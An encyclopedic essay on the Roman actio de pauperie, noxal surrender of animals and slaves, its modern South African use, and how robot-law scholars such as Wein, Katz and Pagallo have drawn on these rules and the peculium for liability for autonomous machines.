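# Roman liability for animals and noxal surrender as precedents for autonomous machines

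## The Roman owner's liability for harm done by animals

Under Roman law, the owner of an animal could be liable for harm it did even if he had done nothing wrong. The victim's lawsuit, the *actio de pauperie*, went back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written law code, of about 450 BC. The owner could either pay for the harm or hand over the animal. A similar rule applied to slaves, who could act and reason for themselves but could not be sued. Since the 1990s, writers on robots have returned to both rules because a machine that chooses its own actions can hurt someone even when its owner was careful, and the victim cannot sue the machine.

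Most of what we know about the Roman rules comes from the jurists, private legal experts who held no judicial office as such but gave opinions on cases and wrote commentaries on the statutes and the praetor's edict. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of the civil courts, listed in his edict the lawsuits ("actions") he would allow. For each case he issued a formula, a short written instruction that told a lay judge what to establish and what to order. In AD 533 the emperor Justinian published the Digest, fifty books of extracts from the jurists' writings. Book 9 opens with a short title on four-footed animals, most of it by Ulpian, who wrote in the early third century AD and often cited much older jurists such as Quintus Mucius and Servius, from the last century of the Republic. Justinian's compilers shortened and sometimes altered what they copied, so scholars still argue over whether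 particular phrases are Ulpian's or theirs.

### Fault and the lex Aquilia

The main statute on damage that people did to property was the lex Aquilia, a resolution of the plebeian assembly proposed by a tribune named Aquilius. Anyone who unlawfully killed another man's slave or herd animal had to pay the owner the slave's or animal's highest value in the past year. Over centuries, the jurists developed this and the statute's other provisions into what Ernst (2022), in *The politics of the lex Aquilia*, calls a comprehensive and nuanced law of damage to personal property.

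Ulpian took "unlawfully" to include harm caused by carelessness. The standard could be hard on the defendant. Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, held a muleteer liable if he lacked the skill or strength to hold his mules and they ran over a slave. He reasoned that nobody should take on a task when he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness makes it dangerous to others.

Liability under the lex Aquilia required someone capable of fault. The jurist Pegasus asked of an insane man who had caused damage, "how can anyone be negligent who is not in his right mind?" (*The Digest or Pandects*, trans. Scott, 1932). Ulpian agreed, and compared the case to damage by an animal or a tile falling from a roof. If an animal did harm and no one had been careless, the victim had no claim under the lex Aquilia, but the *actio de pauperie* covered the harm.

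### The action and its conditions

The name comes from *pauperies*, the word in the Twelve Tables for what the animal had done. Jackson (1978), in *Liability for Animals in Roman Law*, calls it an archaic term of obscure meaning. Alan Watson connected it with *pauper* and translated it as "the state of being unproductive", in which case the old rule would have concerned damage to a household's means of production. Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de pauperie*, finds this convincing, though it remains a conjecture.

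By Ulpian's time the word was a technical term for damage done without any legal wrong by the doer. Ulpian explained that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason (*sensu caret*). Klausberger observes that this ties wrongdoing to the ability to tell right from wrong and leaves fault out of the action. The victim did not have to show that the owner had been careless. Under the older Laws of Eshnunna and Code of Hammurabi, both from ancient Mesopotamia, the owner of an unruly ox was liable only if he had learned of the danger and done nothing about it.

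Claimants did not have to own the damaged thing. Paul, a contemporary of Ulpian, allowed a borrower or a fuller (a cloth-cleaner) to sue, both of whom would be liable to the owner for the loss. Gaius allowed free people injured by an animal to sue as well. They could recover compensation for medical costs and lost work but not for disfigurement, since a free person's body could not be valued in money.

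The animal had to be a quadruped, and probably a domestic one. Ulpian wrote that the action concerned "every kind of quadruped", which Klausberger takes to mean every kind of domestic or farm animal. Some scholars think the Twelve Tables covered only the main working animals, such as oxen, horses, mules and asses. Jackson suggests that the farmer may originally have answered only for animals of direct benefit to him, which would have left out rams and dogs, but the jurists applied the action to both. Paul allowed an *actio utilis* for harm done by other kinds of animal, using a formula adapted to remove the requirement that the animal be a quadruped. Klausberger says that the hazard does not depend on how many feet an animal has, though he would limit even this extension to domestic animals.

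The defendant had to own the animal when the victim sued, because liability followed the animal that did the harm (*noxa caput sequitur*). A groom or borrower who merely had charge of it could not be sued in this action, though he might face a claim for his own carelessness. Harm counted as *pauperies* even if the animal did not strike the victim directly, as when an ox crushed someone with the wagon it was pulling.

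The most difficult condition was that the animal must have acted *contra naturam* (against nature). The jurists seem to have added this condition by interpretation, since the words do not appear in the formula as modern scholars reconstruct it. Servius spoke of an animal whose wildness had been stirred up (*commota feritate*), and Ulpian generalised this to harm by an animal "moved by some wildness contrary to the nature of its kind", in Watson's translation.

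### The jurists' cases

Servius's examples were a horse in the habit of kicking that kicks someone, an ox in the habit of goring that gores someone, and mules that do damage out of extreme savagery. In each case the owner is liable because the animal's wildness has broken out. The mention of habit is puzzling, because kicking is hardly against the nature of a horse that always kicks. This also makes it look as if the owner's knowledge of the vice might have mattered. Jackson suspected that someone had tampered with the passage, because the mule example breaks off abruptly and the ox closely resembles the goring oxen of Eshnunna and the Book of Exodus. Klausberger suggests instead that Ulpian wanted to rule out a defence, since it would be unfair to deny a claim to a victim who knew nothing of the horse merely because its outbursts had become regular.

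A case from Servius's pupil Alfenus supports the view that an owner could be liable even if the animal had no habit of causing harm. A groom was taking a horse to be stabled at an inn when the horse sniffed a mule. The mule kicked out and broke the groom's leg. Alfenus was asked whether the groom could sue the mule's owner, and he answered that he could, without mentioning the mule's past behavior.

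Ulpian reaches the opposite result for a horse in pain. If someone strikes or wounds a horse and it kicks a third person, the owner owes nothing and the person who hurt the horse pays. The claim against him is an *actio in factum*, which the praetor granted on the model of the lex Aquilia because the defendant had not done the damage with his own body. The owner is liable, however, if the horse kicks someone who was only stroking or patting it, because a pat does not explain a kick the way pain does.

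The jurists agreed that someone who provoked an animal into doing harm should pay, but they disagreed about the form of the claim. Proculus allowed an action under the *lex Aquilia* itself against anyone who provoked a dog into biting. Julian allowed that action only if the provoker was holding the dog, and otherwise gave an *actio in factum*.

It is hard to attribute wildness to a mule that upsets its load onto a passer-by. Ulpian refused the *actio de pauperie* if the cause was rough ground, the driver's negligence or too heavy a load, and sent the victim to a suit for wrongful damage. That suit required fault, so a careless driver was liable, but if a careful driver had bad luck on rough ground, it seems that neither he nor the owner owed anything. Ulpian may have assumed that taking a loaded mule over such ground was itself careless.

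Ulpian discussed a dog that breaks away from the person leading it "on account of his viciousness" and hurts a passer-by. He denied the action against the owner, and made the handler liable, if another person could have held the dog more firmly or if the handler should never have taken it to that place. Klausberger reads this as a comparison with what a reasonable handler would have done. Where a person was at fault, the victim therefore had to sue that person rather than rely on the owner's liability without fault, even though the animal had also behaved savagely. If the handler was not at fault, the owner presumably bore the loss.

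When one animal provoked another into doing damage, the victim sued the provoking animal's owner. Quintus Mucius applied the same reasoning to two rams or bulls that fought until one killed the other. The dead animal's owner got nothing if it had been the aggressor. If the survivor had been the aggressor, its owner had to pay for the dead animal or hand over the survivor.

Finally, a man running away from someone, perhaps a magistrate, dashes into the nearest shop, where a fierce dog bites him. Paul reports that some authorities refused him an action but would have allowed one if the dog had been loose, though he does not explain why. Klausberger thinks the man's own carelessness was decisive, and that a loose dog would have changed the result because the owner would then have been seriously careless too. The formula did not let the judge divide the loss, so he had to put all of it on either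 the owner or the victim. Under a plainer rule in the *Pauli Sententiae*, a later handbook that circulated under Paul's name, a victim who provoked the animal has no action against its owner or keeper.

### What "against nature" meant

Medieval commentators glossed *contra naturam* as "against the nature of its kind". According to El Beheiri (2021), *Actio de pauperie*, they argued that most horses do not kick and most oxen do not gore, which is why people call them tame. A horse that habitually kicks therefore still acts against its nature, because the standard is the species rather than the individual horse's record. The gloss does not explain why the Roman jurists cared about nature.

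Jhering (in 1867) and Litten (in 1905) argued that the Roman jurists were looking for something like fault in the animal. The jurists liked to rest liability on blame, so they treated a tame animal that turned savage as the nearest thing to a wrongdoer. Klausberger counts Milena Polojac among the modern scholars who take this view. According to El Beheiri, part of her argument is that the early Romans thought of animals in human terms, and that this influenced the Twelve Tables. In her view, later praetors and jurists were more rational but kept the references to the animal's nature.

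Klausberger himself sees a test of causation, in which the judge asked where the danger had come from. The owner was liable if it came from the wildness that remains in any tamed animal, since that risk went with using the animal, but not if it came from a man with a stick, another animal or the victim's own rashness. El Beheiri reaches much the same division by distinguishing movements that start within the animal from those set off by something outside it.

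The two theories give the same result in most cases. A horse that kicks out in pain is blameless, and the danger came from outside it. A ram that starts a fight is both "guilty" and the source of the danger. Quintus Mucius's interest in which animal provoked the other does sound like a concern with blame, which gives the older view some support.

Still, the texts favour Klausberger for the classical period. Ulpian says explicitly that an animal cannot commit a wrong, and it would be odd for him to base the action on the animal's wrongdoing a few lines later. The dog cases are even harder for the fault theory to explain. The dog in the shop bites the same man in the same way whether it is chained or loose, and the dog on the lead is as vicious under a strong handler as under a weak one. The outcome changes with the conduct of the people around them, so the animal's "guilt" cannot determine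 it. The test of origin is not enough on its own either, because the led dog's own wildness was among the causes, so it has to be combined with the separate rule that a person at fault pays first.

The earliest law may have held the animal itself responsible. Ulpian still explains the old word *noxia* as "the offence itself", and the surrender of the animal looks like a relic of that idea. According to an old report, a law of King Numa made a man who ploughed up a boundary forfeit to the god, together with his oxen. But Klausberger concedes that no direct evidence shows Romans treating an animal as liable for a private wrong, and concludes that the idea survived only in the structure of the action.

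### The escaped bear and the edictum de feris

Ulpian excluded wild beasts from the action "on account of their natural ferocity", and gave the example of a bear that escapes and does harm. The victim cannot sue the former owner, because he ceased to own the bear when it got away. For the same reason, anyone who kills the bear may keep the carcass. Under ordinary property law, as Gaius taught in a passage El Beheiri quotes, a captured wild animal belongs to its captor only while he keeps it in custody. Once it is out of sight, or in sight but hard to pursue, it regains its natural freedom and belongs to whoever takes it next.

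The passage gives two reasons that are not quite consistent. Natural ferocity would exclude every bear, including one in a cage, while loss of ownership excludes only a bear that has escaped. Tony Honoré supposed that an explanatory sentence between them had been lost. Andreas Wacke thought it absurd that a lion's owner could excuse himself by saying that lions are aggressive, and would have allowed the action as long as the animal was still in captivity. Jackson also believed that the classical action covered wild animals, and thought the opening words might be a later insertion. Klausberger counters that the opening is unqualified and that no Digest case grants the action for a wild animal. The exclusion is also what one would expect if *contra naturam* meant that a tame animal had turned wild, since a bear that mauls someone is acting according to its nature. Whether the action covered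 a caged bear remains open to argument, but on either view the victim of an escaped bear could not recover under it.

So the rule was weakest for the most dangerous animals. The curule aediles, the magistrates who supervised the markets and streets and also put on public games, dealt with part of the problem in the *edictum de feris*, the edict on wild beasts. They forbade anyone to keep a dog, boar, wild boar, wolf, bear, panther or lion where people commonly passed, in such a way that it could injure someone or do damage. Onida (2025), in *Ferae bestiae*, sets out the penalties:

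- for the death of a free man, 200,000 sesterces in classical law (200 solidi in Justinian's text);
- for injury to a free man, whatever sum the judge thought fair;
- for other damage, double its amount.

Paul extended the ban to any other harmful animal, whether it was loose or on a chain that could not hold it. The defendant could not escape liability by surrendering the animal.

The edict made the animal's keeper liable, whether or not he owned it. Onida explains the change by arguing that a man has no lasting hold over a wild animal, so liability attached to his actual control of it in a place where it could reach the public. Klausberger adds that the keeper was best able to control the risk and often profited from the animal, as with beasts for the arena. However, the surviving texts differ on who the defendant was. The version in Justinian's *Institutes*, his textbook for students,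 calls him the owner, while the *Pauli Sententiae* has "owner or keeper". The aediles' own words, as the Digest preserves them, refer only to having the animal there.

Klausberger classes this as strict liability, meaning the keeper paid whether or not he was at fault. This is open to some doubt because the ban covered only animals kept "in such a way" that they could do harm, and Jackson warns that we do not know how the Romans interpreted that phrase. Liability under the edict also depended on place. Someone who kept a bear beside a road was liable even after it broke loose and he lost ownership of it. If a bear escaped from a remote enclosure and hurt someone in a field, the victim would apparently have had to prove carelessness under the lex Aquilia.

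Dogs fell under both the *actio de pauperie* and the edict, and perhaps under a third rule. The *Pauli Sententiae* mentions a *lex Pesolania* on dogs. Cursi (2025), in *La lex Pesolania de cane*, interprets it as requiring keepers to leash dangerous dogs in public places during the day. Jackson doubted that this statute existed and took the name for a garbled reference to the Athenian lawgiver Solon. Where the *actio de pauperie* and the edict both applied, the *Institutes* allowed the victim to bring both actions. Onida reports Giuseppe Provera's view that the second action eventually yielded only the difference between the two awards, as Romans came to see such payments less as penalties and more as compensation.

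## Paying for the harm or handing over the animal

Noxal surrender (*noxae deditio*) was the owner's right to hand over the animal instead of paying. Brandi Cordasco Salmena (2025) points out in *Si quadrupes pauperiem fecisse dicatur* that no source preserves the full formula of any noxal action, so scholars have had to reconstruct it. Klausberger uses the version by Otto Lenel, who pieced together much of the praetor's edict. Under this version, the judge first had to decide whether the animal had done *pauperies* for which the defendant was obliged either to make good the harm or to surrender the animal. If so, the judge ordered the defendant to pay the value of the harm or surrender the animal, and otherwise acquitted him.

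The owner chose whether to pay or hand over the animal. Ulpian discusses a man whom a judge has ordered "to pay ten or surrender", and explains that under the judgment he owes only the ten. A statute lets him discharge that debt by surrendering the animal, so the victim could enforce payment but could not demand the animal. The passage first describes the judgment as an alternative, then as one for money alone. Lenel thought the first description was genuine and the second a later insertion, and Biondo Biondi thought the reverse, but the owner has the choice on either reading.

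Surrender transferred ownership permanently, and the animal had to be alive. If it had several owners, the victim could sue any one of them for the whole amount. A co-owner sued over a slave had to surrender the entire slave, not just his own share.

### What each side lost

Suppose the harm amounts to D and the animal is worth V. An owner who thinks only of money pays for the harm if D is smaller and surrenders the animal if V is smaller. The victim is left short by D minus V when D is larger, and is fully compensated otherwise.

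If an ox worth 300 does harm of 200, the owner pays 200 and keeps the ox, and the victim recovers everything. If it does harm of 1,000, the owner hands over the ox and loses 300, and the victim bears the other 700. Any harm beyond 300 costs the owner nothing. The value used here should be the price of the ox after the accident, since buyers may pay less for an ox that has gored someone.

The owner could lose this protection, and the victim could lose his claim, if something happened to the ox before the case ended. If the owner sold it, liability followed the animal (*noxa caput sequitur*), so the victim sued the buyer. Klausberger describes the current owner as a kind of "settlement centre", because the victim did not have to find out who owned the animal at the time of the harm. The buyer could then claim against the seller, at least in the case of slaves, because the jurists treated a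 slave subject to a noxal claim as defective goods. Klausberger thinks the same reasoning works for animals. Brandi Cordasco Salmena denies that the maxim applied to animals, and holds that the victim sued whoever owned the animal when it did the harm. That is hard to reconcile with the Digest, where Ulpian applies the maxim to quadrupeds and expressly rules out a suit against the earlier owner.

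The claim ended if the animal died before joinder of issue (*litis contestatio*), when the parties accepted the formula and the case went to the judge. Ulpian does not discuss a natural death during the trial. Klausberger infers that the trial went on and that the owner, with nothing left to surrender, had to pay in full.

Ulpian discusses the case where someone else killed the animal during the trial. The owner then had his own claim against the killer under the *lex Aquilia*, and he had to pay for the harm unless he was ready to assign that claim to the victim in place of the animal. An owner who falsely denied in court that the animal was his had to pay the whole amount and could not surrender the animal instead.

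The results below are for the ox worth 300 that did harm of 1,000. The owner's loss includes the ox's value if he no longer has it.

| What happens | Owner's loss | Victim's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Owner surrenders the ox | 300 | 700 |
| Ox dies before joinder of issue | 300 | 1,000 |
| Ox dies during the trial (Klausberger's inference) | 1,300 | 0 |
| Third party kills the ox during the trial; owner assigns his claim | about 300 | about 700 |
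| Owner falsely denies owning the ox | 1,000 | 0 |

### Slaves and sons

The same choice existed for wrongs committed by slaves and by sons still under their father's power. Gaius, in the *Fourth Commentary* of his textbook, traces these actions to the Twelve Tables for theft, the *lex Aquilia* for damage to property, and the praetor's edict for insult and robbery.

Slaves could commit legal wrongs and animals could not, so the law treated them differently. The victim of a slave's wrong brought the ordinary action for that wrong, adapted to make the master the defendant, and the same requirements applied as against a free man. If a slave damaged something without being careless, he had committed no wrong under the *lex Aquilia* and his master owed nothing. In this respect the law was stricter on the owner of an ox, who was liable if it gored someone in an outbreak of wildness, even though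 an ox could not be careless.

The master also faced any penalty for the wrong. The usual claim for theft was for double the value, so if a slave worth 300 stole goods worth 200, the master owed 400 and would lose less by surrendering him. Because the wrong was the slave's own, he became personally liable if his master freed him, whereas an animal could never become a defendant.

Several people might have claims against a master for wrongs committed by the same slave. Ulpian ruled that the master should surrender the slave to the first claimant to obtain judgment, and that later claimants could not enforce theirs. By surrendering the slave, the master limited his total loss to the slave's value. A master who paid instead kept the slave but still faced claims for the slave's other wrongs.

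A master could also try to avoid liability by giving up the slave before anyone sued. Julian held that a master who abandoned a thieving slave was free of the claim, since the slave no longer belonged to him. But the praetor allowed an action against anyone who fraudulently gave up control of a slave to avoid a suit, and the defendant in that action could not surrender the slave instead of paying. The Digest does not explain how to tell an honest abandonment from a fraudulent one.

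According to Book IV of Justinian's *Institutes*, a surrendered slave could ask the praetor for his freedom, even against his new master's will, once he had found enough money to make good the harm. A father surrendered a son by a formal sale. The jurists of Gaius's day disagreed about whether this took one sale or three, but by Justinian's time fathers no longer surrendered their children. The *Institutes* condemns the practice as inhumane, especially for daughters, and notes that sons can be sued for their own wrongs.

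### The master who knew

A master who had ordered the wrong, or who knew of it and failed to stop it, could not end his liability by surrendering the slave. Ulpian reasoned that if a slave kills with his owner's knowledge, "the owner himself committed the homicide" (Scott's translation).

Paul concluded that a master "knew" of his slave's act only if he could have prevented it. A master who watched from across a river while his slave did damage on the other bank, against his wishes and out of his reach, did not "know" in this sense. A knowing master's liability was personal, so it stayed with him even if he then sold or freed the slave, or if the slave died. Someone who watched another man's slave commit a wrong and later bought the slave could still surrender him, because he had not been the owner at the time.

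This rule came after the Twelve Tables, under which, according to the early second-century AD jurist Celsus, a master faced only a noxal action even if he had known about the wrong. Celsus suggested that the old law expected slaves to disobey orders to do harm, while the *lex Aquilia* excused a slave who would have died for refusing. Julian rejected that excuse and allowed a noxal action in addition to the action against the master himself. Ulpian agreed with Julian, though the victim could collect only once.

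Surrendering an animal was likewise no answer to a claim under the *lex Aquilia* for the owner's own carelessness.

### From revenge to a limit on liability

Most historians think surrender began as a way for the victim to get hold of the culprit and take revenge. By the second century AD, Gaius treated it as a protection for the owner.

There is little direct evidence that the Romans originally wanted revenge on the animal. It is an inference from the order of the words in the Twelve Tables, a Greek parallel and the structure of the action. In Ulpian's report of the Twelve Tables, surrender comes first and payment second. Plutarch records a law of the Athenian Solon that required the owner of a dog that bit someone to deliver it to the victim, tied up, and he doesn't mention compensation. Klausberger reads the Greek law as providing for revenge and the Roman one as a step towards compensation,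 since it let the owner pay.

Historians also disagree about whether the Twelve Tables offered payment at all. Carlo Pelloso argues that they allowed only surrender for wrongs by slaves and sons. Gaius justifies the choice between payment and surrender as fair to a master who had no part in the wrong, but according to Celsus, the Twelve Tables made no distinction based on whether the master knew. Pelloso concludes that Gaius read the law of his own time back into the Twelve Tables. Brandi Cordasco Salmena defends Gaius and believes that surrender served a mainly economic purpose from the start. Ulpian says that the Twelve Tables gave both options for animals, at least. He wrote more than six centuries later, but there is no better evidence of what they contained.

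The end of the development is much clearer. The rule that a claim lapsed if the animal died before joinder of issue would suit a law meant to hand over the animal that did the harm. If Klausberger is right that the owner had to pay in full when the animal died after joinder, surrender had by then become a privilege, and the owner bore the risk of losing that privilege.

### Was the limit fair?

Gaius thought it unjust for a father or master to lose more than the culprit's body because of the wickedness of a son or slave. Justinian's textbook repeats this and calls the reasoning excellent. The argument has some force if the master is innocent, and the jurists applied it consistently, since a master who could have prevented the wrong lost this limit on his liability.

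But the victim is usually innocent too. Someone has to bear the 700 of the 1,000 in damage that surrendering the ox doesn't cover, and Gaius gives no reason why it should be the victim rather than the owner. Klausberger objects that surrender is poor compensation when a nearly worthless animal does great harm. An owner could reply that the victim would recover nothing without the noxal action, and would have been no better off if a free man with no money had done the damage. These are good reasons to have the action, but they don't explain why a rich owner should be able to limit his liability to the animal's value.

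### South Africa: the action without surrender

Dutch colonists brought Roman law to South Africa, where the *actio de pauperie* is still in use but surrender of the animal is not. In April 1924 a maid took a two-year-old boy to visit a friend who worked in a house at Muizenberg, near Cape Town. The friend's employer kept three terriers, which grew excited at the sight of a leash, and one of them bit the boy's leg. His father claimed £30 and medical costs. The magistrate and the court above both found for the dogs' owner, and the case then went to the Appellate Division, the country's highest court.

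Innes (1927), in *O'Callaghan NO v Chaplin*, had to work out how much of the Roman law had survived in Holland. The Dutch jurists disagreed about whether surrender was still in use. Vinnius had declared in a single sentence that it was not, while Grotius and Groenewegen held to the Roman rule. Innes checked one of the two authorities Vinnius relied on and found that it gave Vinnius little support.

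The court kept the action and held that a dog's owner is liable simply as owner if the dog attacks someone who was lawfully there, did not provoke it and was not careless. Innes reasoned that some victims would otherwise have no remedy, and that the owner should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim. He also wanted to avoid the English common-law rule, under which an owner was strictly liable only if he already knew of the animal's vicious tendencies. Kotzé, another of the judges, wrote that a man who chooses to keep an animal "must make adequate compensation" when it injures an innocent person. Wallis wrote in *Van Meyeren v Cloete* (2020) that surrender had fallen into disuse by then.

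The 2020 case shows how little noxal surrender could leave a victim. In February 2017, three cross-bred dogs, largely pit bull terrier, attacked Mr Cloete, a gardener and refuse collector, on a street in Port Elizabeth. Surgeons amputated his left arm. He claimed R2,341,000 (Lowe 2018, *Cloete v Van Meyeren*). Under the Roman rule, the owner could have handed over the dogs instead of paying.

Mr van Meyeren, who was away from home, said he had kept the gate padlocked and an intruder must have broken it open. Wallis plainly did not believe him. Both padlocks were badly rusted, and a neighbour had seen the gate shut only minutes before the attack. But Mr Cloete's counsel argued the appeal on the trial judge's findings, so the Supreme Court of Appeal had to assume there had been an intruder.

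The court then had to decide whether a stranger's wrongdoing excused the owner. In *Lever v Purdy* (1993) the same court had excused a man whose house-sitter failed to lock up a vicious dog. Mr van Meyeren wanted the exception to cover third parties who had never been in charge of the animal. The court refused and dismissed his appeal. The intruder had not taken on responsibility for the dogs, and the open gate only gave them the opportunity to attack. Wallis wrote that the owner was in substance arguing that he was not at fault, which had never been a defence to this action.

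Now that owners can no longer surrender the animal instead of paying, an owner who meets the conditions of the action can avoid liability only through the exceptions, and Wallis was wary of widening them. He even doubted whether *Lever* had struck the right balance, since the victim there had settled his claim against the house-sitter for nothing. He observed that house-sitters and dog-walkers often cannot pay, whereas an owner can probably cover the risk with ordinary household insurance. Insurance limits the owner's loss, as surrender did, but the insurer pays the rest of the victim's claim up to the policy limit.

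## How robot-law writers have used Roman animal and slave law

Robot-law writers have borrowed more from Roman slave law than from Roman animal law. A slave could bargain and keep accounts, so he resembles trading software more closely than an animal does. Writers who compare robots to animals have mostly used modern animal law, which has no noxal surrender.

### Owners of slaves and owners of machines

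Wein (1992) made an early comparison in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, which begins with everyday disputes over automated equipment. In one case, a bank's computer recorded that Dorothy Judd had twice withdrawn money from a cash machine, but her employer confirmed that she had been at work on both afternoons. The judge believed her and awarded her $800. Wein expected such disputes to become more complex as machines took over the work of employees.

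Wein used history to argue that owners should pay for harm their machines do. Roman masters at first had to hand over a slave who did harm, and later they could pay instead. In Wein's view, the master answered for the slave as he would for any other property. That reasoning stopped working when free employees replaced slaves, since nobody owns an employee. The common law still made employers pay for wrongs that employees committed in the course of their work, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, but now because the employer had the money to compensate the victim. Wein argued that machines were now replacing employees. He called automation "slavery flourishing anew, without moral qualm" and concluded that the older reasoning, based on ownership, applied again.

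Wein's historical sketch leaves out much of the Roman rule. A master was liable only if the slave was at fault, not simply as the owner of a tool, and he could limit his loss by surrendering the slave. Wein mentions surrender but not that it limited the master's loss, so the owner of a machine ends up with a heavier liability than the Roman master had.

Wein also wanted some machines to bear legal duties of their own. His main example was the automatic defibrillator, which monitors heart patients and treats them without a doctor. He called such machines "legal agents", with duties but no rights. Roman law gives this idea some support, because a slave was responsible for his own wrongs and the victim could sue him for them once he was free. But a duty to pay is worth little to the victim if the machine owns nothing.

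### The peculium and software agents

In *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), the technology lawyer Katz proposed giving a fund to software agents that buy and sell online. A programming error could make such an agent pay far too much for everything it buys. If the owner had to honour every contract, the error could ruin him, but if he could disown them, sellers would be reluctant to deal with such agents at all. Members of an exchange can settle the matter among themselves in a framework agreement, but Katz thought this kept out too many potential traders.

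Roman merchants had a similar problem with slaves. Under the basic rules, a master took the benefit of his slave's contracts without being bound by them, so selling to a slave on credit was risky. The praetor solved this using the *peculium*, a fund the master let the slave manage. It could include money, goods and even other slaves. Legally it all belonged to the master, but in practice people treated it as the slave's, and slaves commonly used it to buy their freedom. A merchant could sue the master on the slave's contract up to the value of the fund at the time of judgment, even if the master had forbidden the deal. If the deal had enriched the master, the merchant could recover that benefit as well.

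Katz wondered what stopped a master from emptying the slave's fund before judgment. According to the Digest, the praetor counted anything the master had fraudulently taken out as still part of the fund. Even an honest master had an advantage over other creditors, because he could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. If the fund was worth 1,000 and the slave owed his master 300, outside creditors could reach 700. If two merchants were each owed 500, the first to obtain judgment collected in full and the second got 200. Neither merchant had a register showing the size of the fund or the claims against it.

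Katz's scheme would supply that register. Each software agent would have an identity that others could check online, with a record of its owner, the size of its *peculium* and the claims that might fall on it. An insurer or bank would back the *peculium*, probably asking for a deposit of the full amount at first, then accepting a smaller deposit and an annual fee once it understood the risk. Registering would limit an owner's liability to the *peculium*. Owners who did not register would be strictly liable for whatever their agents did. Katz expected exceptions to the limit, most obviously for fraud and for supplying dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

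He barely discussed harm to strangers. In a footnote he described noxal surrender as a form of limited liability, but called it a blunt instrument because the slave's value was unrelated to the cost of the harm. He then speculated that someone injured by a robot might have the right to take ownership of it.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White discussed the Roman slave in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). A slave could make contracts for his master without being a legal person, and they argued that a program could do the same under the modern law of agency.

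### Robots as animals

In 2009, Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed that the law should treat a semi-autonomous robot much as it treats a domesticated animal. In *Liability in Robotics* (2010), Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues instead distinguished between dangerous and safe robots, by analogy with dangerous-dog laws, under which a legislature can ban or restrict particular breeds.

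This second version is closer to the *edictum de feris* than to the *actio de pauperie*. The aediles also picked out dangerous kinds of animal in advance and restricted where people could keep them. The *actio de pauperie* applied to ordinary working animals, and a judge decided after the event whether the particular animal had turned wild.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that robots and animals have things in common, such as their usefulness as assistants and people's tendency to grow attached to them, but argue that the analogy misleads about legal liability. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) finds some of their criticisms valid and others less so. One difference that clearly matters for liability is that a company designs a robot and may keep updating it for years after the sale, whereas a dog has at most a breeder. A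 lawyer who thinks only of the dog and its owner may therefore overlook the defendant who could most easily have prevented the harm. This is a reason to add the maker as a defendant, but it doesn't settle whether the owner should pay too.

### Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots*

In *The Laws of Robots*, Pagallo (2013) brings the animal and slave comparisons together. He distinguishes robots that people use as tools from robots that act as agents, such as a trading program that commits its owner to a purchase. He looks at what each kind would mean for criminal law, contracts and torts (wrongs that give the victim a civil claim, such as careless injury).

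He likens robots to animals because both are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive thing responds to its surroundings, an autonomous one can change its own state without an outside prompt, and an adaptable one can change its own rules of behavior. A dog has all three properties, unlike a hammer, which has none. Adaptability matters most for an owner's liability, because two robots of the same model may come to behave differently in different homes. None of the properties requires consciousness or an understanding of right and wrong, so a robot can have all three and still, like Ulpian's animals, be incapable of committing a legal wrong.

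Pagallo considers three models for holding owners liable when their robots harm strangers, based on the law's treatment of animals, children and employees. The models differ mainly in what the victim has to prove and how the defendant can avoid liability.

| Model | United States | Italian Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable. So is the owner of a domestic animal he had reason to know was unusually dangerous. Otherwise the victim must usually prove carelessness, though many states have stricter laws on dog bites. | Article 2052: the owner or user pays, even if the animal had strayed or escaped, unless he proves that a chance event caused the harm. |
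| Child | The victim must usually prove that the parents were careless. Many states also make parents pay, often up to a fixed sum, for deliberate damage. | Article 2048: the parents of a minor who lives with them pay unless they prove that they could not have prevented the act. |
| Employee | The employer pays for wrongs committed within the scope of employment, however careful he was. | Article 2049: the employer pays for wrongs committed in the course of the employee's duties, and cannot escape by proving that he was careful. |

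The choice of model could decide a case. Suppose a household robot with a clean record knocks over a visitor. Under the ordinary American animal rule, the visitor would have to show the owner was careless. Under the Italian rule, the owner would have to prove a chance event to avoid liability, which can include unforeseeable conduct by the victim or a third party. If the law treated the robot as an employee, neither its clean record nor the care the owner took would help the owner.

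Articles 2048 and 2049 require an unlawful act by the child or employee, while article 2052 requires only that the animal cause damage. Roman law drew the same distinction between slaves and animals. To apply the child or employee model to a machine, a court would have to decide what it means for a machine to act unlawfully, perhaps by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless.

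Pagallo's comparison with animals draws little directly on the *actio de pauperie*. In the first four sections of his chapter on torts, he works from modern rules and mentions neither *pauperies* nor noxal surrender. The Roman institution he uses in that chapter is the *peculium*. Article 2052 of the Italian Civil Code does descend from the *actio de pauperie* by way of the French Civil Code, but it does not require that the animal act against its nature, it applies to people who use the animal as well as to its owner, and it does not let the defendant hand the animal over.

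### The digital peculium

Pagallo introduces the digital *peculium*, a fund set aside for a robot's debts, to deal with contracts made by trading robots. He worries that increasingly autonomous programs could ruin the people they trade for. Strict liability would protect the other party, but he observes that its traditional purpose is to reduce the scale of a risky activity. An owner who must pay for every accident, however careful he is, can lower his bill only by using fewer machines. Pagallo wants people to be able to use them, so he prefers insurance and the *peculium*. The owner then risks only the fund, and the other party knows there is money to collect.

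He then extends the fund to harm suffered by strangers, and models the cap on the 1952 Rome Convention, a treaty on damage that foreign aircraft do to people and property on the ground. A victim has to prove only that the aircraft, or something falling from it, caused the damage. The operator pays even if he was not at fault, but only up to a limit that depends on the aircraft's weight. The limit is 500,000 gold francs for an aircraft of up to one tonne, rises in steps to 10.5 million for one of fifty tonnes, and keeps rising for heavier aircraft. The operator loses the cap if he caused the damage deliberately.

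Pagallo's extension of the *peculium* to wrongs departs from the Roman scheme. Roman law used the *peculium*, the fund a slave managed, for the slave's contracts and the noxal actions for his wrongs. Ulpian states the general rule that a claimant could not reach the *peculium* on a penal claim, the category that covered most private wrongs. The master could instead limit his liability for a wrong by surrendering the slave, whatever the size of the fund. Pagallo can therefore cite Rome for a fund that limits liability and for a limit on liability for wrongs, but the Romans did not use the fund to set that limit.

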